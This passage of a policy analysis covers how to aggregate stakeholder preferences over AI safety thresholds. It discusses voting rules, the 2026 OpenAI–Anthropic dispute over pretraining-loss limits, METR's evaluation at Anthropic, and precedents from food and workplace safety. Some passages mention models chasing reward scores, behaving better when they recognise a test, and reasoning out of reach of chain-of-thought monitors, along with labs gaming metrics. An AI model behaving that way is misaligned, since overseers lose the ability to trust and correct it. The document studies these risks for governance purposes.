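Choosing a citizens' panel by lot from a register protects it from packing, because nobody can get in by volunteering or by inventing names. Most members would also have no money at stake. But a small panel can misrepresent the public by chance. If 60% of the public wants a threshold of 25 or lower, a random panel of 25 people has about a 15% chance of a median above 25. With 101 people, the chance falls to about 2%. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline, and a larger panel doesn't correct for that. The lottery also doesn't determine how much weight the panel's vote should have relative to a regulator's or a lab's.

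An engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack would also endanger people abroad, who can't leave the risk the way a lab can leave an agreement. Adding two more citizens' panels from other countries, each reporting 24, would lower the plain median in the example from 26.5 to 25. But a foreign government could also report 24 to hold back American companies, and its report would count the same as any other. There is also no obvious way to weight countries. One vote each would give a country of a million people as much say as India, while votes in proportion to population would let a few large countries dominate.

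Like a lab, the country where the labs are based can refuse the result. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration emphasized voluntary measures led by industry, whereas the first such declaration, backed by 28 signatories in 2023, had focused heavily on safety. For now, people abroad have more influence through their own laws than through a shared vote. The EU can apply its 10^25 threshold to an American company that wants to sell its models in Europe, because leaving would mean giving up a large market. Countries with small markets have much less leverage.

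## When participants report facts as well as wishes

A lab's preferred threshold depends on both how it weighs safety against cost and what it knows about the danger. Suppose again that Lab B has kept secret its test results on the hacking abilities of models at 10^25 FLOP. Lab A and Lab B honestly report their peaks of 26.5 and 27, and the median rule sets the threshold at 26.5. If Lab B had shared its results, Lab A would have preferred and reported 25, and the threshold would have been 25.

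The proof that honesty is safe takes each peak as fixed, so it covers what participants want but not what they know.

### What the median leaves out

Suppose all participants have the same values, and each one's estimate of the best threshold is off by an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The average of *n* estimates then has variance σ²/*n*, while the median of a large group has variance of about πσ²/(2*n*). The ratio of the first to the second is 2/π, or about 64%, so a median of 100 estimates is about as accurate as an average of 64. With five estimates, the ratio is about 70%.

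The median loses accuracy because it ignores how far away the other estimates are. If the median is 26.5, an estimate of 23 has the same effect on it as an estimate of 26, although 23 is stronger evidence that the threshold should be lower. But ignoring distance also helps the median resist exaggeration, so a designer can't fix the inaccuracy without losing that protection.

Averages do worse than medians when very large errors are common. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, the median of a large group has half the variance of the average. Errors in estimates of catastrophic risk may well follow a similar pattern, since there is little data to correct a wild guess. Neither rule corrects an error that everybody shares, as when all the labs rely on the same flawed test.

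### When others know something useful

Once participants care about what the others know, honestly reporting their own first estimate may no longer be their best choice. Under the lowest-report rule, the panel's report matters only if it is the lowest, so everyone else must have seen less alarming evidence. If the panel respects that evidence, it should report a somewhat higher number than its own evidence suggests. Under the median rule, a report matters when equal numbers of other reports lie above and below it, so a participant with an extreme estimate should report a number closer to the middle.

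Grüner and Kiel (2004) compared averages and medians for such groups in *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations*. The median does better when each member's best choice depends only weakly on what the others know, and the average does better when the dependence is strong. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, also describes conditions in which an average can beat a median.

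A small model with five participants shows why. Let *sᵢ* be a participant's own estimate and *s̄* the average of all five estimates, both measured from the number that everyone expected beforehand. The participant's ideal threshold is

(1 − *β*)*sᵢ* + *βs̄*,

where *β* is the weight it gives to what the whole group knows. If *β* is 0, only its own estimate matters. If *β* is 1, all five want the same number and need only to find it.

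Suppose the estimates are independent and normally distributed, losses grow with the square of the distance, and reports can take any value. Under averaging, each participant multiplies its estimate by 5 − 4*β*. At *β* = 0 this is a fivefold exaggeration, because one report makes up only a fifth of the average. At *β* = 0.9 the factor is 1.4, and at *β* = 1 everyone reports honestly. In this model, averaging gives a smaller total loss than the median only if *β* is above about 0.86.

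The parties to the AI dispute are probably well below that figure, since a lab and a citizens' panel could agree on every fact and still want different thresholds. Independent engineers who estimate how often a safeguard fails might be close to 1. Averaging therefore suits technical estimates by people with no stake in the answer better, and the median is better for the wishes of interested parties.

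### What an interested expert will reveal

A regulator could ask Lab B what it knows. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much experts will reveal when they can't prove what they say and want a different decision than the listener does.

Suppose the regulator's best threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 23 to 28. Only Lab B knows where it is, and Lab B wants a threshold half a step higher. If the regulator believed exact figures, Lab B would report a figure half a step too high. The regulator would expect this and subtract the half step, so exact figures can't be credible.

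Lab B can credibly make a vaguer statement, saying only whether the true number is below or above 24.5. The regulator then picks the middle of that part of the range, which is 23.75 or 26.25. If the true number is exactly 24.5, Lab B wants 25, which is 1.25 steps from either choice. Lab B prefers 23.75 if the true number is lower and 26.25 if it is higher, so it has no reason to name the wrong side.

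The more Lab B's interests differ from the regulator's, the less it can convey. If *b* is the gap between what the two want, as a share of the whole range, the number of distinct messages is at most the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. A gap of half a step in a five-step range makes *b* equal to 0.1, which allows two messages. If Lab B wants a full step more than the regulator, two messages are still possible, but the dividing line drops to 23.5, so nine times out of ten the message is only "above 23.5". At a gap of 1.25 steps, nothing Lab B says is credible.

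This changes when the regulator can check the evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when listeners know an expert has evidence, they treat silence as a bad sign, and the expert may have to disclose everything to avoid the worst interpretation. The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether Lab B ran any tests. A law that makes labs register their tests before running them would therefore make it harder to hide the results.

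### Pooling forecasts

A body can also ask experts for probabilities and leave the choice of threshold to someone else. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extended Moulin's theorem to this task. Each expert gives a full forecast over an ordered scale, such as the yearly damage from AI accidents. The rule applies a generalized median at each level of the scale, which in this invented example is the plain median.

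| Yearly damage of at least | Lab | Academic | Regulator | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| $100 million | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

No expert can bring a pooled figure closer to its own by misreporting. The regulator thinks the pooled figure of 10% in the first row is too low, but it already reported a higher figure, and raising its report further wouldn't change the result. Laraki and Varloot call this property level-strategyproofness. It holds at every level of damage, so the experts don't need to know in advance how much damage would trigger a duty.

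Taking the median at each level can hide a minority's warning. If two of three experts are certain there will be no disaster and the third is certain there will be one, the median probability is zero. Laraki and Varloot also describe a proportional rule, which would give a probability of one in three. This rule is level-strategyproof too, and it seems the better choice for catastrophes, where a lone dissenter may have seen something the others missed.

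The guarantee applies to experts who want the pooled figure to match their own belief. A lab that believes the chance is 0.5% may want officials to believe it is zero, and would then report zero. The banks that submitted figures for Libor had a similar motive. Laraki and Varloot mention conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the American drug regulator, which follows their advice about 70% of the time. A strategyproof rule would reveal which result such an adviser prefers, but the regulator needs to know what the adviser believes.

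### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays experts according to how well their stated probabilities match what later happens. A well-designed rule makes reporting what they believe the most profitable choice on average. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

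Penalizing inaccurate forecasts encourages honest reports about the weather, because forecasters soon learn whether it rained. For rare disasters, the incentive to be honest almost vanishes. Suppose a lab believes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000. Under a quadratic penalty with a maximum of $1 million, the lie costs the lab an average of 81 cents a year. A logarithmic penalty, at $1 million for each unit of the natural logarithm, raises that to about $1,400, which is still far less than the $2 million the lab would save by avoiding a test.

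If the lab is right that the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, then on average 999 years out of 1,000 will pass without one, and in each of those years an understated forecast scores better than an honest one. If the catastrophe does happen, the lab may be bankrupt and unable to pay the penalty. For these reasons, Laraki and Varloot rule out payments when an event is far in the future or its consequences could be catastrophic. Scoring rules could still be useful for forecasting more frequent events, such as security incidents at a lab in the next three months.

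### A common limit on pretraining loss

Even if the participants agree on a threshold, someone has to measure models against it. In late 2026 senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about what to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, by pretraining loss. A lower figure means that a model predicts text better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. The losses run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (fragments of text). A loss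 of 0.732 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could monitor AI behavior better. One possible milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

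In the essay, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in a window of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). This window is easy to mistake for the proposed limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

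OpenAI could reach the window soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. From 0.732, the faster rate would bring OpenAI to 0.70 in under three months, and the slower rate in about a year and a half. The acceleration could partly reflect how OpenAI measures loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

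On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more generally for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither OpenAI essay proposes outside checks.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article valuable, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures. He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

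Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model in 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. A limit of 0.70, applied to these figures without adjustment, would have banned every Claude model on the list.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code and some code is easier to predict. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, a total loss of 100 on a passage is 1.0 per token if the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.5 if it is split into 200, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

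Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for this, and OpenAI researchers said that an adjustment wouldn't be hard. To also correct for the different test sets, every lab would need to test its models on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of all their training data.

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss misses what happens in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. 机器之心 gives the following figures. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.

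| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning had trained o1 to reason through problems before answering. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

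A lab could also make its loss look worse on purpose. It could change the last phase of pretraining, add a second training objective or use test data in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning might still produce an equally good product, and customers don't pay for a low loss, so the lab would lose almost nothing. To lower its score on a broad capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also called perplexity easy to game. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game, but agrees that a lab could game perplexity if it tried.

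Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to combine smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also points out that labs could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan fears that heavy reinforcement learning is more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misbehavior, four recent models, from smallest to largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better just because it was being observed.

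OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that this happens but expects the monitors to improve too. Each company could be arguing from sincere concern, and outsiders have little data to test either argument.

The same substitution could happen with any limit on a single measure. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more capable systems. If Lab B has to accept a compute threshold of 26.5 when it wanted 27, it may reach the same ability through a kind of training that doesn't count toward the threshold. Kaplan would therefore track several measures together: pretraining loss, capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This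 makes substitution harder, but with several thresholds instead of one, the median no longer guarantees an efficient result.

### Voting on risk, measuring from outside

A legislature could separate the wishes from the facts. The participants would vote only on how much risk is tolerable, and independent evaluators would determine which systems exceed that level.

Suppose five participants vote on the acceptable yearly chance of an AI accident that kills more than 50 people. The panel says 1 in 1,000,000, the regulator 1 in 100,000, Lab A 1 in 10,000, Lab B about 1 in 3,000 and Lab C 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 10,000. Lab B's secret test results no longer need to influence anyone's vote, because the evaluators can obtain them directly.

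The separation works only if the participants trust the evaluators. If Lab A would accept a true risk of 1 in 10,000 but expects the evaluators to overstate every risk tenfold, it will vote for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. A panel that expects the labs to mislead the evaluators will vote for a lower threshold than it otherwise would. Both honestly report the number they want in the law, but their votes again mix what they value with what they believe. Tolerable risk also depends on the benefits of AI, which are also disputed.

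According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is one example of such access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team inside Anthropic studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work was equivalent to about 2.5 full-time jobs. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

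METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newest internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

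The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and safety advocates might share it, but a company that wanted to hide bad news could also give it.

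METR negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, and a table in the assessment describes the important items that METR could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had that right, readers might have mistaken the public evidence for all the evidence.

Access to private documents also showed how a company can describe an uncertain estimate in its own favor. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's speedup of the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The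 public wording was defensible, but readers were unlikely to guess how close the estimate was to 2.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found a plainer error while reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this.

Even good access may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The cause of the speedup is also disputed. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests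 that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier.

An evaluator for a binding threshold would need at least what METR had, including unreleased models, records of both stages of training and interviews with staff. It would also need a right to return that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. A public body with a duty of confidentiality could read the unredacted evidence, so the company could protect its trade secrets without hiding the evidence from all outsiders. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, though Congress would then have to keep the secrets.

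### Who turns risk into a number

Splitting the task gives a great deal of power to whoever translates the tolerable risk into a measurable limit. Suppose the group votes for a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, and the law needs a compute threshold. One evaluator thinks a model at 10^25 FLOP carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, so the threshold should be 10^26. Another thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, so the threshold should be 10^24. The first evaluator would set the threshold at 10^24 only if the group voted for 1 in 1,000,000, which is the panel's own figure. Appointing the second evaluator therefore has the same effect as letting the panel decide alone.

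The labs and the panel would see this and compete over the appointment of the evaluators. The evaluators may also make value judgments that look technical. If a duty applied once research progress had doubled in speed, METR's estimate of 1.9 times would fall just short, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would leave a good chance that the true figure was above 2. Whether the duty applied would then depend on who had to prove what, and a cautious evaluator and a permissive one could reach opposite answers from the same data.

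The choice of metric can matter as much as the number. Pachocki and Kaplan both want to avoid AI development that people can't control, but a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, while a limit on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5. Whoever drafts the first version of a rule also has an advantage. Davidmanheim objected that a good-faith search for a common rule shouldn't leave the other companies to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

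A legislature can limit this power by setting the standard of proof itself and requiring evaluators to publish their method before they apply it to any model. It could also appoint several evaluators and pool their estimates. Averaging makes better use of what the evaluators know than taking the median does if they are independent and have no stake in the result, but the median is safer if the labs and the panel have each appointed an ally.

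## How standards committees have set safety numbers

Interested parties in other fields have argued over safety limits for decades, and in food safety they sometimes settle them by vote. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards. These standards don't bind governments directly, but a national measure based on one is presumed to comply with World Trade Organization rules, so a Codex limit on drug residues can be valuable to countries that export meat.

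The rules of the Codex Alimentarius Commission give each member country one vote and require only a majority of the votes cast. On subjects within its authority, the European Union votes for all its member states that are present. In practice the Commission tries to avoid voting. FAO's *Draft Amendment to the Rules of Procedure* sets out the norm that members must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote on a standard only if those efforts fail. The Commission amended this part of its rules at its 23rd session, according to FAO's *Improvement of Procedures for the Adoption of Codex Standards*.

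Many delegations also wanted to require a two-thirds majority. FAO's *Measures Intended to Facilitate Consensus* records that Australia objected because this would make it harder to adopt new standards or revise old ones. The simple majority rule stayed in place, and in 2012 delegations used it to decide a dispute over a drug for pigs.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that keeps pigs lean. The EU bans it and refuses meat from animals that have eaten it. Several large meat exporters, including the United States, wanted an international limit on residues so that they could sell such meat more widely.

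The proposed numbers came from JECFA, a committee of independent experts that FAO and WHO convene. According to the meeting report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), JECFA concluded in 2004 that people could safely consume up to 1 microgram a day per kilogram of body weight. It recommended a limit for each kind of tissue and estimated that people would take in about half the safe amount. JECFA confirmed its conclusions in 2006 and kept the same limits in 2010 after reviewing new Chinese data.

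China remained worried about residues in lungs and other offal. Other opponents objected to giving animals drugs only to make them grow, and said that Codex should consider consumers' concerns as well as science. After the Commission failed to agree in 2010, an informal group of eleven members tried and failed to find a compromise. Most of the votes that followed were on procedural questions about whether and how to vote.

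| Year | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hold the next vote in secret? | 64 | 54 |
| 2011 | Vote on the limits at this session? | 59 | 68 |
| 2012 | Vote in secret? | 92 | 41 |
| 2012 | Vote on the limits? | 68 | 64 |
| 2012 | Adopt the limits? | 69 | 67 |

*Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) gives the figures for 2011, and USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives those for 2012. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) lists the adopted limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, and reports seven abstentions. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 votes.

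The procedural votes were an imperfect measure of opinion on the drug. In 2011 some delegations were ready to accept the limits but thought a vote would damage the Commission's credibility. USTR, the American trade office, complained that year that political considerations were clouding the decision. In 2012 the EU asked for a secret ballot. A secret ballot protects a small country from pressure by its trading partners, but it also prevents the country's own citizens from checking how it voted.

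The result gave exporters a useful argument in trade disputes, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* pointed out, but it didn't open the European market. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft statement for EU ministers, supported keeping the ban and warned that adopting standards by slim majorities undermines their credibility. The ministers later deplored the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). Opponents had pointed out in 2011 that China and the EU together produced 70% of the world's pork. Each country had one vote regardless of how much it produced, but a limit is of little use as a shared standard if the largest markets ignore it. The United States, which was on the winning side, welcomed the limits but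 said that voting should be a rare exception.

### The power to draft the proposal

A yes-or-no vote on one proposal can adopt a different number from the median of everybody's preferred numbers. The members of Codex couldn't vote for 5 micrograms in muscle instead of 10. Suppose the 67 opponents all wanted zero, 20 of the 69 supporters wanted 5, and the rest wanted 10. The median would be 5, but the vote would still adopt 10 if those 20 preferred it to having no international limit.

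The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal modeled this kind of vote in 1978. One party drafts a proposal, the others can only accept or reject it, and rejection leaves the existing number in place. If everyone dislikes a number in proportion to its distance from their peak, a majority accepts any proposal closer to the median peak than the existing number is. The drafter can therefore propose whichever of those numbers it likes best.

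In the running example, the peaks, as powers of ten, are 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27, with a median of 26.5. If there is no testing duty yet, which corresponds to a threshold of 28, any proposal above 25 and below 28 will win. If proposals come in steps of a tenth, the citizens' panel can propose 25.1 and get it, because Lab A prefers 25.1 to 28. If Lab B drafts the proposal, it can get its own peak of 27.

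| Existing threshold | Result if the panel drafts | Result if Lab B drafts | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 25.1 | 27 | 26.5 |
| 26 | 26 (no change) | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| 24 | 24 (no change) | 27 | 26.5 |

In the first row, the choice of drafter changes the FLOP threshold by a factor of about 80, even though the same five participants vote honestly both times. The drafter has the most power when the existing number is far from what the median participant wants. Romer and Rosenthal found a real example in Oregon, where school boards could propose a large budget because the fallback budget was so low if voters rejected the proposal.

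Voting honestly is safe here, since a participant who faces only two options gains nothing by voting for the one it likes less. But a participant can gain by lying about its peak in the discussions before the vote. If Lab A falsely convinces the panel that its peak is 27, the panel will expect any number at or below 26 to fail, and will propose 26.1. Lab A likes this much better than 25.1, which the panel would otherwise have proposed.

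JECFA, the FAO/WHO expert committee that advises Codex on veterinary drug residues, recommended the ractopamine limits from toxicological data. Because the figures came from JECFA rather than from exporters or importers, no one country could gain as much at the drafting stage. The parties fought instead over what JECFA should examine. The EU and others opposed asking it to evaluate another drug, zilpaterol, because the EU would block consensus on the result anyway. FAO's lawyer advised that substances meeting the criteria had always gone on the list for evaluation, and the Codex Commission followed that advice in 2012.

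The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted limits for zilpaterol in 2023, again by a vote (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2023). Members first had to vote on whether to proceed, and the debate had lasted more than a decade (Jukes, 2023, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*). By 2012, limits for a growth hormone for dairy cows had been waiting for final adoption since 1995. A party that prefers no limit to the proposed one can gain a great deal just by preventing a decision.

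### Limits on workplace air

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Since 1946 its committee has published yearly lists of limits, called threshold limit values, for chemicals in workplace air. The association describes them as concentrations that nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made almost the whole 1968 list legally binding. Many other countries copied the lists.

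The committee assigned individual members to review the evidence on particular chemicals and develop limits. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that employees of Dow and DuPont had primary responsibility for limits on their own companies' products, including Dow's insecticide Dursban and DuPont's Lannate. Company employees also held two of the four seats on a subcommittee on substances that cause cancer.

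Castleman and Ziem then reviewed the association's published reasons for its limits as of 1986. For 104 of nearly 600 chemicals, unpublished information from companies had been important, and for 15 of these it was the only basis. They could obtain written copies of far less than half of this material. In its reasons for the limit on zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber-making, the association mentioned many years of industrial experience without harm, but the company behind the statement said there had been no organized study of the workers. In another case, the association described a DuPont experiment in which no rats died, but left out that all six had testicular damage. It is unclear whether DuPont had told the committee about the damage.

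None of this proves that the companies asked for limits they knew to be unsafe. The best evidence that they did is a 1975 letter by Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who was leaving the committee. Elkins wrote that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the "action levels used in their own plants". An action level is normally set below the limit to prompt precautions before anyone reaches it, so some gap was to be expected. But Elkins knew the field well and thought that many of the recommendations were far too high.

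Companies could also influence a limit by choosing which facts to share. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data to the association, "particularly" where the company felt that a limit was too low. Even if everything DuPont sent was true, a committee that hears from companies mainly when they want a limit raised will end up with limits that are too high.

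Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee in the 1960s, knew it depended on industry and called the chemical companies' contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". An anonymous data bank produced almost nothing of value, and company doctors had worried that courts could demand its contents in lawsuits. Announcing proposed changes in advance worked better, presumably because it gave companies a specific number to dispute. In 1964 this brought in data that led to 9 of that year's 23 new limits.

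### Limits that followed existing practice

In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested whether the limits protected workers as the association said. They used the human exposure studies the association had cited, keeping only those that reported both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many became ill or irritated. In the studies behind the 1976 list, 17% of the people exposed at or below the limit had suffered some adverse effect, compared with 14% in the studies behind the 1986 list.

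For example, the association set its limit for acetone at 1,000 parts per million, although the study it cited had found slight irritation at 300. It set the limit for butyl alcohol at 50 parts per million, a concentration at which all ten volunteers in an experiment had felt pronounced throat irritation.

The overall percentages depend heavily on a few large studies. One group of 784 people exposed to quartz dust accounted for half of the adverse effects in the 1986 data, and excluding it lowers the overall percentage from 14% to about 9%. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly all workers, though many of the effects were mild.

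Roach and Rappaport also found that, in the 1976 data, how far exposures were above or below the limit had no detectable relation to how many people suffered effects. The limits were more closely related to the exposures measured in the studies, which accounted for 26% of the variation in the limits in 1976 and 61% in 1986. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected what people at the time thought industry could achieve.

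The 61% probably overstates how closely the limits followed exposures. For 1986, Roach and Rappaport looked only at studies with exposures at or below the limit, and this selection by itself makes exposures and limits rise together. The 1976 figure doesn't have this problem, and it shows a weaker relationship in the same direction. The association's early history is further evidence, since according to Castleman and Ziem it acknowledged in 1948 that the limits balanced health against cost to industry.

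A committee can set limits that match existing practice without anyone lying. If most of the available studies describe factories as they are, and most of the experts have worked in them, those limits will seem natural. The American AI laws that mirrored what developers already did may be another example. Taking the median of the companies' preferred numbers would not have corrected this, because most companies would have preferred the exposures they already had.

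### The association's reply

The association's defenders rejected the criticism. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee in 1988, described the limits as health-based recommendations with published documentation and acknowledged that they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger claimed that in more than 40 years no worker whose exposure stayed at or below the limits had been seriously harmed.

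The records on asbestos and arsenic are hard to reconcile with that claim. By 1964, according to Castleman and Ziem, nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying of cancer or lung disease caused by their work, and their average exposure had been roughly at the limit. The association raised its arsenic limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic meter in 1948 without explaining why, and later supported the higher figure with a confidential report from a smelting company's doctor. In 1978 OSHA set a legal limit of 10 micrograms.

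The association published operating guidelines for the committee in 1989 and later required members to declare conflicts of interest and stand aside from decisions in which they had one. It now says it bases its limits only on health, without regard to cost or feasibility. These rules address the worst problem Castleman and Ziem found, that companies were drafting limits for their own products. They do less about missing evidence, because a company with no seat on the committee can still withhold its studies.

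The committee has often lowered its limits. The limit for benzene fell from an early value of 100 parts per million to 10 by 1988, and the limit for vinyl chloride fell from 500 to 5. Most of OSHA's legal limits for chemicals still date from the 1968 list. OSHA tried to adopt the association's newer list in 1989, but a federal court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't justified each limit individually.

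### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear and aviation regulators worked out their safety numbers from other risks and from accident records, rather than asking the interested parties for their preferred numbers and combining them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its main goals compare the danger from a reactor with the dangers people already face. For someone who lives near a nuclear plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should likewise be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal works out at

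0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year.

The accident statistics are facts, but the commissioners themselves had to judge what share of ordinary risk was small enough, and they chose 0.1% after asking for public comment. Companies could argue for a larger share, but exaggerating their wishes did not automatically raise the result, as it would have if the commissioners had averaged the requests.

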